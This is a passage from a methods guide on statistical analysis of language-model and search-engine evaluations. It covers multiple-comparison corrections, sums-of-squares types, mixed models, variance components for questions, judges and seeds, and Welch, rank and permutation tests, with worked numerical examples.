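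Under Holm's procedure, the effect of worked examples in the team's table is easily significant. The procedure then compares the interaction's p-value of 0.035 with a threshold of 0.025 and stops, so the interaction is not significant after correction. Cramer and colleagues would not correct for a single hypothesis stated in advance, but the team's plan listed three questions. Cramer and colleagues also note an oddity in the method: whether one factor is significant depends on the p-values of the others. If the p-value for templates had been 0.001, the interaction would have been significant at a threshold of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, is less strict, but the interaction's p-value would still be above its threshold of 0.033.

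Smith and Cribbie advise collecting more data when an interaction is not significant but accounts for more than a negligible part of the variation, and here it accounts for about 7 per cent. With six runs per cell, the standard error of a difference between gains would fall from 1.15 to 0.82 points. The team should fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs and retesting until p drops below 0.05 makes false positives more likely.

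Replication can take the place of a formal correction for multiple tests. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) covers four factors and their six pairwise interactions on each of five benchmarks. These 50 tests would yield two or three false positives on average if no factor had any effect. The researchers applied no correction in this first phase. They treated its results as hypotheses and drew conclusions only from effects that recurred at full scale and then on new models and data.

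Correcting for multiple tests doesn't make up for leaving a factor out of the statistical model. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes an audit of how language models respond to personas that combine attributes such as gender identity and sexual orientation, with 738 combinations per language model. The researchers looked for combinations whose results differed from the sum of the separate attributes' effects. When they left out the effects of the templates used to write the personas, the chance of at least one false alarm was as high as 23.5 per cent for one language model. Including the template effects brought it back close to the intended rate.

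### When cells have different numbers of runs

In the team's grid, the sums of squares add up to the total because every cell has three runs. Suppose four runs crash, leaving only the run that scored 70 for template 1 without examples and only the run that scored 77 for template 2 with examples. The cell averages have not changed, but three of template 1's four remaining runs used examples, which raise scores, while only one of template 2's four did. The raw averages are now 74.5 for template 1, 72.5 for template 2 and 73.5 for template 3, so template 2, the best in the full grid, now has the lowest average.

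The effects of template and examples now overlap, and statisticians have three conventions for handling the overlap. Type I adds the factors in order and assigns each one the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained. Type II adjusts each factor for the other main effects and assumes no interaction. Type III also adjusts for the interaction, which amounts to comparing plain averages of the cell averages, however many runs each cell has.

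| Source | Type I, template first | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 8 (p = 0.06) | 0.11 (p = 0.95) | 1.5 (p = 0.50) |
| Worked examples | 60.75 | 60.75 | 67.5 |
| Template × examples | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Residual | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The same 14 scores thus give p-values for the template from 0.06 to 0.95. An analyst who doesn't choose a type gets the software's default. According to Smith and Cribbie's survey, R's built-in anova function uses Type I, the Anova function in R's car package defaults to Type II, and SPSS defaults to Type III.

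Smith and Cribbie recommend Type II because it is the most powerful choice when there is no interaction, and they argue that main effects are not worth testing when there is one. Critics reply that researchers can rarely be sure there is no interaction, and that a non-significant test doesn't establish its absence. The example supports the critics. Type II gives 0.11 by assuming that examples add 4.5 points to every template, although the gains were six, six and three. Type III still compares 73, 74 and 73.5, as the full grid did, but with less data. Smith and Cribbie are right, though, that neither figure helps much in choosing a prompt, because the team will use one cell, not an average over several.

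Rerunning the four missing runs removes the problem. The problem is harder to fix when runs are missing for a reason related to their scores. Levy and colleagues planned 242 runs, dropped 63 that used one resource-intensive technique, and lost 12 more to time limits. Time limits tend to remove slow configurations, and no type of sum of squares can recover the scores those configurations would have had.

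### A full grid of search engines

The same arithmetic works for hundreds of systems. Ferro and Silvello (2016), in *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects*, built search engines from three interchangeable parts. A stop list contains common words, such as "the", that the engine ignores. A stemmer reduces related words to a shared root, so that a search for "connected" also finds "connection". A retrieval model is the formula that scores each document against the query. Combining five stop-list options, five stemmer options and 16 models gave 400 engines. They built another 240 engines with n-grams, which are overlapping strings of n letters, instead of stemmers.

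Every engine in a grid searched for the same 50 topics, which are written descriptions of what a user wants to find. Assessors had already judged which documents were relevant to each topic. The main score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top. Ferro and Silvello treated the topics as repeated subjects, like patients in a drug trial who each receive every treatment. They also treated topics as a random factor, meaning a sample from a wider population of topics.

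On one collection, 400 engines and 50 topics produced 20,000 scores with a total sum of squares of 945.63. Topics accounted for 820.99 of it, more than 20 times the 36.44 for engines, and the residual was 88.20. Topics serve as blocks and have their own row in the table. The F ratio for engines is about 20, although the published table gives 7.4, which does not match its sums of squares. Without the row for topics, their variation would be counted in the residual and F would be about 2.

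The choice of engine can matter even when it accounts for a small share of the total. In a later grid of 330 engines, which Ferro describes in *IMS @ TREC 2017 Core Track*, engines also accounted for about 4 per cent of the total, yet their average precision ranged from 0.10 to 0.26.

Splitting the 36.44 among the components gives 9.89 for the stop list, 5.16 for the model, 4.16 for the stemmer and 17.01 for the interaction between stop list and model. The other interactions total about 0.2. Nearly half the variation between engines therefore came from how particular stop lists and models worked together.

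*Towards an Anatomy of IR System Component Performances* (Ferro and Silvello, 2018) examined that interaction further with 612 engines using stemmers and 816 using n-grams, on 100 news topics and 100 Web topics. On news, a widely used model called BM25 reached an average precision of 0.238 with a short stop list and a stemmer, and 0.158 with neither. Another model, based on word probabilities, scored 0.197 with both and 0.191 with neither. The better model therefore depends on whether a developer uses these two aids, which an average over both conditions would hide.

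That comparison removes the stemmer as well as the stop list, but the grid showed almost no interaction between stemmers and models. Ferro and Silvello suspect that their design lacked the power to detect an interaction, since they calculated a power of 0.10. But they based that calculation on the observed effect, so the low power mostly reflects how small that effect was.

Tukey's test showed that using a stop list mattered more than the choice of list, though on news the shortest list (33 words) did worse than the others, and on Web pages the longest (733 words) did best. The size of an effect also depended on the measure. On news, the stemmer's effect under expected reciprocal rank, which gives most weight to the very top of the results, was about a tenth of its size under average precision.

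Ferro's later grid used the Lucene software instead of Terrier, and an archive of the *New York Times*. The table compares the results for average precision. Each figure is the share of variation that a source accounts for after removing the variation due to the topics and the other sources.

| Source | Terrier, news | Terrier, Web | Lucene, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop list | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
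| Stemmer | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.244 |
| Retrieval model | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Stop list × model | 0.117 | 0.092 | Not significant |
| Stemmer × model | Not significant | Not significant | 0.021 |

The stemmer's large share of the variation in the Lucene grid came mostly from one poor option, five-letter n-grams, which Ferro had included as a level of the stemmer factor. When he removed the 66 engines that used them, the sum of squares for engines fell from 28.57 to 2.61, and the proportion of engine pairs that differed significantly under Tukey's test fell from 28.9 to 1.9 per cent. A component's share of the variation therefore depends on which options the experimenter puts in the grid, and a single poor one can account for most of it.

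The n-grams do not explain why the stop list no longer mattered in the Lucene grid, where BM25 scored much the same with or without one. Ferro suggests that the new documents or the new software could be responsible, but both changed at once, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing the two grids.

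## Shared questions, judges and seeds: mixed models and variance components

The prompt team drew new questions for every run, which kept its 18 scores independent. Most evaluators can't do that because their benchmark has a fixed set of questions. Every system answers the same ones, and often a single judge model grades all the answers. Scores on the same question tend to move together, because a hard question lowers all of them. Similarly, a judge's strictness affects every score it gives, and a training seed affects every repeated test of the model it produced.

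Ordinary analysis of variance treats scores that share a question, judge or seed as independent, so it can understate or overstate the precision of results. When two systems answer the same questions, pairing makes the gap between them more precise than the analysis suggests. When one judge grades every answer, a system's average score is less precise than the analysis suggests, because the judge's strictness affects every answer and grading more answers doesn't average it out. A mixed model handles both cases by giving each shared source of variation its own term.

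### Four questions and two prompts

Suppose a judge marks the answers to four questions out of ten, under prompts A and B.

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

If the analysis ignores the questions, the prompt has a sum of squares of 2 and the residual is 46 on 6 degrees of freedom, so F is 0.26 and p is 0.63. But 45 of that 46 comes from some questions being harder than others. Giving the questions their own row in the table leaves a residual of 1 on 3 degrees of freedom, so F rises to 6 and p falls to 0.09.

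A mixed model describes each score as a sum:

score = μ + δ × I + b + ε

Here μ is the average under prompt A, and I is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B, so δ is the gap between the prompts. The item effect b is how much easier or harder a question is than average, and ε is the residual. The model treats b and ε as random draws from normal distributions with mean zero, so it needs only the variance of b in the population the questions came from, not a separate parameter for each question.

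The variance between questions is a variance component, meaning the estimated variance due to one random source. The mean square for questions is 45 / 3 = 15. Each question has two scores, so this mean square estimates the residual variance plus twice the variance between questions. The residual variance is 1/3, so the question component is (15 − 0.33) / 2 = 7.33.

For a complete table like this one, the mixed model has no advantage over the extra row. It becomes useful when systems have different numbers of runs, when some scores are missing, or when scores share questions, judges and seeds at once. In a simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), deleting 3 per cent of 7,200 ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

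A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. The analyst fits the model twice, once as written and once with δ fixed at zero. The likelihood of each fitted model measures how probable it makes the observed scores, and the test statistic is

λ = (likelihood without the gap) / (likelihood with the gap).

The ratio λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 is evidence of a gap. In the example it is 1/9. If there is no true gap and the data are plentiful, −2 ln λ follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, because the two models differ by one parameter, and it exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. Here it is 4.39, which gives p = 0.036. The F test gave p = 0.09 for the same scores, which is more trustworthy because the chi-squared approximation is too lenient with only four questions.

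### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed when the experimenter wants to compare the particular levels tested. The team's three templates are fixed, because it will adopt one of them. A factor is random when its levels are a sample from a larger population. The benchmark questions are random, because the team wants to know about questions of that kind rather than these specific ones. The analysis estimates the effect of each level of a fixed factor, but for a random factor it estimates only the variance of the effects across levels.

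The same factor can be fixed or random, depending on the claim. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule to apply before seeing the data. An evaluator should average over a factor only if the reported result will not name its level and any level could stand in for another. Instruction wording usually meets both conditions. The number of worked examples fails the first, because papers report "zero-shot" and "two-shot" accuracy by name, so each number needs its own comparison.

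Averaging over conditions can hide a reversal. Li and Ni tested language models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, using 16 combinations of wording and answer order. With no worked examples, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points, but with two examples Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6. Averaged over both conditions, Qwen2-1.5B led by 6.4. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 pairs of models reversed in this way, and in 15 of them the average still showed a single winner. Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC, its score no longer dropped with two examples when Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns of a chat, so the format of the examples mattered as well as their number.

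If the evaluator is unsure, Li and Ni recommend reporting the levels separately, since wrongly separating them costs only some power.

Prompt wordings aren't always interchangeable either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treated prompt wording as a random factor in a study of the MMLU benchmark. One of the five wordings omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until a length limit cut them off. Without that wording, the prompt terms accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the average score. If Messing had kept it and marked the truncated responses wrong, the figure would have been 70 per cent. An estimated prompt component therefore applies only to the set of wordings the experimenter chose to include.

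### A result that depended on the training settings

An early example from machine learning shows how much the choice of random factors can matter. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) re-examined BART+R3F, which a public leaderboard listed as the best system for summarising text. R3F fine-tunes the language model BART with a penalty that discourages it from losing what it learned in its original training. The developers had listed three possible strengths for the penalty and two kinds of random noise, and reported the best result from ten seeds.

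Hagmann and colleagues first compared the best R3F model with the best plain BART model on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles. They used Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and gave each article its own random effect. Plain BART scored 44.15 and R3F 44.72. The likelihood-ratio test gave p < 0.0001, but the effect size (the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores) was only about 0.1.

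They then added the training settings to the analysis. Three penalty strengths, two kinds of noise and five seeds made 30 versions of R3F, which averaged 41.06 against 44.15 for plain BART. The p-value was again below 0.0001, but now in favour of the baseline, with an effect size of 0.38. The variance components showed why. Differences between articles accounted for about 56 per cent of the variance among the R3F scores, penalty strength for about 15 per cent, and seeds and the kind of noise together for 1 per cent.

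The first result shows that a developer who finds the right penalty strength can gain about half a point. The second describes a developer who picks one of the three strengths at random, which isn't how developers choose. The three values were also the original developers' shortlist, not a sample from any population, so under Li and Ni's rule penalty strength should be treated as a fixed factor and the comparison repeated at each value. The reversal therefore shows that the gain depends on careful tuning, which counts against a method designed to make fine-tuning more stable. It doesn't show that plain BART is the better summariser.

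Treating hyperparameter settings as a random factor makes more sense when the experimenter draws them at random. *DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) did this with three image classifiers that learn from a few examples. It combined each classifier with two optimisers, ten seeds, 15 randomly drawn configurations per seed and ten reruns, for 9,000 runs in all. Likelihood-ratio tests found significant effects of both configurations and seeds, with p below 0.000001 for each. The variance components showed a difference in size that the p-values did not, since the standard deviation of accuracy was 4.2 points between configurations and only 0.6 points between seeds. The figure for configurations also depends on the ranges they were drawn from, and narrower ranges would have made it smaller.

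### Accuracy on this benchmark, or on questions like these

Questions can be fixed or random too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, defines two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, of which the benchmark is treated as a sample.

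The two have different standard errors. If the model attempts each of n questions r times, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy follows the formula given earlier for plots of wheat:

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (n × r).

σ_b² is the variance between questions in the model's true success rate, and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the σ_w² term remains.

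For example, take a model with 70 per cent accuracy on 200 questions, with σ_b² = 0.15, σ_w² = 0.06 and five attempts per question. The standard error is 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. With 100 attempts per question, it falls to 0.2 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 2.7 points for generalized accuracy, because repeating the same questions gives no information about other questions.

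Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, a mixed set of difficult tasks, and general knowledge in several languages. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, on the science benchmark some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A mixed model for right-or-wrong answers, explained in the next section, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but these depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. The wider universe of questions is also an assumption, since benchmark authors rarely draw their questions at random from a larger set.

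Splitting the variance also shows whether to add questions or repeat attempts at the same ones. The models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but success varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task, and relatively more from repeated attempts on the logic task.

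Published leaderboards do not always estimate what their readers want to know. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals include only variation between reruns of those tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for a different sample of tasks and for differences in the software through which the models act, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model is better at command-line work, although it describes those reruns well enough.

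### From a pilot to a better design

The formula for generalized accuracy is a simple case of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Educational researchers use the theory for tests in which a pupil's mark depends partly on the questions and partly on the examiner. They first run a pilot that crosses the sources of variation, for example by having every judge grade every answer, and estimate a variance component for each source. They then use these components to calculate the standard error of untried designs.

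The calculation divides each component by the number of separate levels that a design averages over. With items and judges as the only sources,

variance of the average = σ_item² / (number of items) + σ_judge² / (number of judges).

Suppose a pilot that scores answers from 0 to 1 gives an item variance of 0.16 and a judge variance of 0.0025. The judge standard deviation is then 0.05, so judges typically differ in strictness by a few points out of a hundred.

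| Items | Judges | Gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.049 |

Adding two judges reduces the standard error slightly more than adding 9,900 items. With one judge, the standard error cannot fall below 0.05, the standard deviation between judges.

The judge component is easy to overlook because it is small. Two scores from the same judge have a correlation of only 0.0025 / 0.1625 = 0.015. But when every pair of n scores has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1) × ρ times what it would be if they were independent, which is a factor of about 155 for 10,000 scores. An analyst who treats those scores as independent, which is false replication again, reports a standard error of 0.004 instead of 0.050. The resulting 95 per cent interval would contain the average over all judges only about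 12 per cent of the time. With 100 items it would do so 78 per cent of the time, so scoring more items with the same judge makes the interval less trustworthy.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these contests under five prompt wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording covered the average over all 15 combinations reasonably often with 100 contests, but only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000.

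Real designs also need interaction terms. If judges disagree about particular items, each pairing of an item with a judge contributes its own deviation, and the formula gains σ_item×judge² / (items × judges). Seeds fit into the same scheme. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of game-playing agent with 30 seeds each and replayed every saved agent three times on the same 64 maps. This separated variation between training seeds from chance variation in a single evaluation. Detecting a 10-point gap in the final success rate would take about ten seeds per agent type, matched between the two. But a common yes-or-no summary, whether an agent had "acquired" the task, was 76 per cent evaluation noise and would need about a hundred. Replaying a saved agent took about a minute, while training a new one took five or six, so for that summary, replaying saved agents is the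 better first step.

### Where the variance lies in judged and unjudged benchmarks

Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges graded 141 responses from four language models under several prompt wordings. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the benchmark's average score (not in individual scores). Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 16.7 per cent, and disagreement that depended on the prompt for 12.4 per cent. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8 per cent, and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5 per cent.

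These shares support using three judges and three wordings, which would cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one of each, for nine times as many calls. Running all five wordings with three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 per cent, for 120 times as many calls as the original design.

MMLU has an answer key and so needs no judge, and its variance divides very differently. Differences between items within the same subject accounted for 72.2 per cent of the variance, and differences between subjects for 7.7 per cent. The models under test contributed 6.7 per cent on average, and the tendency of particular models to fail on particular items contributed 10.5 per cent. The first priority for MMLU is therefore to add questions. With the same budget, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the allocation that Messing's projections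 recommended.

Messing also tested three-way interactions, such as the one between item, prompt and temperature. They were statistically significant, as even tiny effects can be with thousands of scores, but they were negligible in size, so Messing left them out of the model.

The AILuminate result comes from only 36 demonstration prompts and three judges. About 94 per cent of responses were clearly safe, so nearly all the disagreement came from a few borderline cases. A harder set of prompts could show a different pattern. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.

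### When judges disagree about which system is better

If the same judge grades two systems and is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels out of the gap between their scores, so the judge component in the constructed case would not affect the comparison. The interaction between system and judge, which is the extent to which judges favour different systems, would still affect it.

This interaction can reverse a conclusion. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, asked three language models mental-health questions written in different styles, then had three evaluator models classify the answers, including by whether they advised the patient to seek medical care. For the same answers from a Llama model, the evaluator OLMo found this advice more often when the patient had written with few details than when the patient had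 paid attention to details. The evaluator Qwen found the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant.

Across all the classifications, the three evaluators agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, each pair gave the same label more than 96 per cent of the time, but only because nearly every label was "no". A study that used only OLMo would have reported a significant difference between the two styles, one that used only Qwen would have reported a significant difference in the opposite direction, and one that used only the third evaluator, a Llama model, would have found no significant difference.

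Treating the judges as a random factor guards against this. When every judge has graded both systems, the analyst can calculate each judge's gap between the systems and treat those gaps as the observations. Suppose one judge scores system B 3 points above system A, another scores it 2 points above, and a third scores it 2 points below. The average gap is 1 point, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.6 to 7.6. Each judge's gap may be highly significant, but three judges who disagree this much can't show whether judges in general would prefer system B.

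Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what this means for the size of a benchmark. The variance of the gap between two systems is

2 × [σ_system×item² / n_items + σ_system×judge² / n_judges + σ_rest² / (n_items × n_judges)],

where σ_rest² covers the remaining variation. Adding items shrinks two of the terms but leaves the system-by-judge term unchanged. If its standard deviation is two points, one judge and unlimited items still leave a standard error of 2.8 points, and a gap of less than 5.5 points cannot be significant.

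Anand measured these components with 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems on four sets of items. The outcome was reliability, the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge, adding items raises reliability only up to a ceiling. For six current judge models scoring answers from 0 to 5, that ceiling was 0.798 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets. The conventional target is 0.8.

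Changing the grading method made more difference than adding judges. Replacing the general scoring rubric in Anand's main experiments with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3 on the same material. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of having them score each answer alone, raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986, although that result rests on only 11 systems. In these pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator has to run both orders.

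Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a five-point scale. All 17 were below 0.63 points, the smallest gap that Anand considered detectable with 30 items and one judge, and below the 0.54 that applies to MT-Bench's full 80 items. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the threshold includes disagreement among nine judges as noise. The threshold would be lower for a paper that claims only that one named judge prefers its system. The comparison is also lenient in one respect, because the threshold is 1.96 standard errors and an experiment detects a true gap of that size only half the time.

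### Components estimated from a few judges

All these projections depend on the variance components, and a pilot with three judges estimates the variance between judges from three numbers. The table shows how uncertain the estimate is when the pilot finds a standard deviation of 5 points between judges. Its figures hold if judges' strictness follows a normal distribution and the pilot has enough items to measure each judge precisely.

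| Judges in the pilot | 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 to 31 points |
| 6 | 3.1 to 12 points |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 points |
| 30 | 4.0 to 6.7 points |

More items don't narrow these intervals, and a pilot often gives its least precise estimates for the components that matter most to a judged benchmark. In Kishore's simulated study, three language models used four prompt wordings to rate 120 pieces of writing on a scale from 0 to 5. The estimated variance was 0.077 between models (95 per cent interval 0.020 to 4.136) and 0.053 between wordings (0.016 to 0.996). The interval for run-to-run noise, which rested on thousands of ratings, was 0.104 to 0.112.

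Uncertainty about the judge standard deviation can change the recommended design. Suppose the team in the constructed case can collect 300 gradings. The first column of results uses the pilot's estimate of the judge standard deviation, 5 points, and the second uses the lower end of the three-judge interval.

| How to spend 300 gradings | Standard error if judges vary by 5 points | Standard error if judges vary by 2.6 points |
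|---|---|---|
| One judge, 300 items | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| Three judges, the same 100 items | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Three judges, 100 different items each | 0.037 | 0.028 |

Three judges on the same 100 items are better than one judge on 300 if judges vary by 5 points, but worse if they vary by 2.6, and we can't tell from the pilot which is the case. Dividing 300 items among the three judges is best in both columns, so a team that can supply the extra items can choose that design without a precise estimate of the judge variance component. However, the design makes a poor pilot because, with only one grading per item, disagreement between judges about an item can't be distinguished from a difference between items.

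An estimate of zero for a variance component doesn't by itself rule out a small positive variance. The formula subtracts one mean square from another, and analysts report zero when the result is negative by chance. *CyclicJudge* estimated the variance between repeated generations as zero for Gemini and Claude on one benchmark, and its appendix interprets these zeros as negligible variation. An interval would show how large these components could be.

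Which judges the pilot includes matters as much as how many. Anand's original panel had nine judges, including a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. With all nine, the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell from 0.798 to 0.600, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items rose from 5 to 25. The 25 is partly due to the small number of items, and Anand's figures imply that about six judges would be enough with 60 items. Judges are also not independent draws from a population. Among five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family, so a panel from one developer is likely to understate the variance due to judges.

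Agent benchmarks have the same weakness. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks from one leaderboard, each with only two or three scaffolds. The benchmarks' reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability for ranking models by no more than 0.10.

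Those are central estimates, and the intervals around the scaffold results are wide. On one web-browsing benchmark, the reliability of model rankings across scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Hardy and colleagues used Bayesian fitting, which combines the data with prior assumptions about how large a variance component is likely to be. This prevents absurd estimates when data are sparse, but they point out that it can't supply information about parts of the design that the data don't connect.

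Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases of a prompt, which are easy to add. Suitable judges are harder to find, so an evaluator with only three should either report the interval for the judge variance component or treat the judges as fixed and limit the claim to that panel. In Kishore's example, treating the judges as fixed raises the reliability of the ratings from 0.93 to 0.98 because disagreement between judges no longer counts as error. The ratings are unchanged, and the higher figure does not apply to a fourth judge.

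An evaluator can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one judge at a time. When Messing did this with the AILuminate panel, the judge-related share of the variance stayed between 68 and 83 per cent, so no single judge was responsible for the result. This check cannot show how a judge from outside the panel would have graded the responses.

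## When scores break the assumptions, and which tests to use instead

Mixed models handle the dependence between scores that share questions, judges or seeds, but independence is only one of the four assumptions behind the classical F test. *IR Systems Evaluation via Generalized Linear Models* (Faggioli, Ferro and Fuhr, 2023) lists all four and reports that linear models, which include analysis of variance, generally tolerate violations. How well they do so depends on the assumption and on the design.

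| Assumption | Sign of trouble | Harm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | Scores that share a question, judge or seed rise and fall together | Often severe | Mixed model |
| Equal residual variance in every cell | Residuals spread out more in some cells than in others | Small if cells have equal numbers of runs, large if they don't | Welch's test |
| Roughly normal residuals | Skew, clumps or a few extreme runs | Usually small, mostly lost power | Rank or permutation test |
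| Effects that add on the chosen scale | Gains shrink near 0 or 100 per cent | Interactions appear or vanish | Logistic model |

With enough runs, a plot of the residuals (each run's distance from its cell's average) against the cell averages shows most of these problems. But with only three runs per cell, one cell's standard deviation would have to be more than six times another's for a standard variance test to detect a difference. The prompt team's 18 runs are too few to confirm that the assumptions hold, so the team has to judge them from how the scores are produced.

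### Unequal variances

The chance variation in a percentage score depends on the score itself. On 2,000 fresh questions, the standard deviation is 1.1 points at 50 per cent accuracy but only 0.4 at 97 per cent. Training can make the variation more unequal, because some recipes give more erratic results than others.

Suppose a team has trained a baseline 20 times, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and an expensive new method 5 times, with a standard deviation of 3. The classical test pools the two variances into one estimate, (19 × 1 + 4 × 9) / 23 = 2.39. The 20 quiet runs dominate that average, and the standard error of the gap comes out at 0.77 points. Welch's test keeps the variances apart:

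standard error = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂) = √(1/20 + 9/5) = 1.36.

It also cuts the degrees of freedom from 23 to about 4, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five noisy runs. For a gap of two points, the classical test gives p = 0.02 and Welch's test gives p = 0.21. If the two methods had equal true means and these standard deviations, the classical test would find a significant difference in roughly a quarter of experiments instead of one in twenty. If the noisy method had the 20 runs, the classical test would instead tend to miss real differences. The two formulas give the same standard error when both methods have the same number of runs, which is a good reason to plan equal cells.

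Welch's ANOVA compares the averages of several groups without assuming equal variances, weighting each group's average by its number of runs divided by its variance. It handles one factor at a time, so a grid that crosses several factors needs a model with a separate variance for each cell.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used Welch's ANOVA as a check in *From XAI to Stories*. Three language models wrote 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, and two judge models scored them from 1 to 5 on four criteria. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 180 explanations and the other two models wrote 240 each, because the researchers did not give DeepSeek-R1 chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason step by step, as it already does. The table compares the F ratios for the choice of language model.

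| Criterion | Classical F | Welch's F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81 | 60 |
| Relevance to lay readers | 108 | 128 |
| Relevance to experts | 332 | 363 |
| Helpfulness | 206 | 261 |

All eight have p below 0.001. The check also confirmed the classical results for the other three factors on all four criteria. It changed the result only in a borderline case. An ordinary t-test found that explanations of one forecasting model's output were more relevant to experts than explanations of another's (p = 0.036 after correction). The Games–Howell test, a pairwise comparison that allows unequal variances, did not find this difference. That test also corrects more strictly for multiple comparisons, so unequal variances may not be the reason. A more basic problem, which neither analysis addresses, is that all 660 explanations concern the same three weeks of electricity use.

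### Skewed scores, ranks and shuffles

Non-normal residuals are less of a problem, because averages of several runs are closer to normal than the runs themselves. The usual harm is a loss of power. Suppose prompt B's best run in the opening example had scored 93 instead of 73. The gap between the prompts would grow from 1 point to 7.7, yet F would fall from 1.5 to 1.1, because the extreme run increases the residual variance proportionally more than the variance between prompts. Training methods that occasionally fail produce such extreme scores, which are discussed further in the section on showing that a difference is negligible.

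The Kruskal–Wallis test avoids this by ranking all the scores together and comparing the groups' average ranks. In the opening example, prompt A has an average rank of 2.67 and prompt B 4.33, whether B's best run scored 73 or 93. The test handles only one factor, so it can't test for interactions. When the groups differ in spread or shape, a significant result means that scores in one group tend to be higher, but that group's average score may not be.

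A permutation test uses the same scores but doesn't assume they are normally distributed. If the two prompts are equivalent, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and any split of the six scores into two groups of three was equally likely. Of the 20 possible splits, 10 give a gap of at least one point in either direction, so p = 0.5. The F test gave 0.29. The permutation value is higher because eight of those ten splits exactly tie with the observed gap. Even if every run of B had beaten every run of A, 2 of the 20 splits would be as extreme, giving p = 0.1. This test therefore can't reach the 0.05 level with three runs per prompt. With four, the smallest possible p is 2/70, or about 0.03.

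Larger experiments have too many splits to list, so the analyst samples them at random. If the scores come in blocks, the shuffling must stay within each block. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) typically shuffles each dataset's scores among the competing methods 10,000 times. Shuffling doesn't fix unequal variances, because runs from a high-variance method and a low-variance one aren't interchangeable even when their true averages are equal.

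### When the scale creates the interaction

Suppose a new prompt adds two points on a hard benchmark and two points on an easy one.

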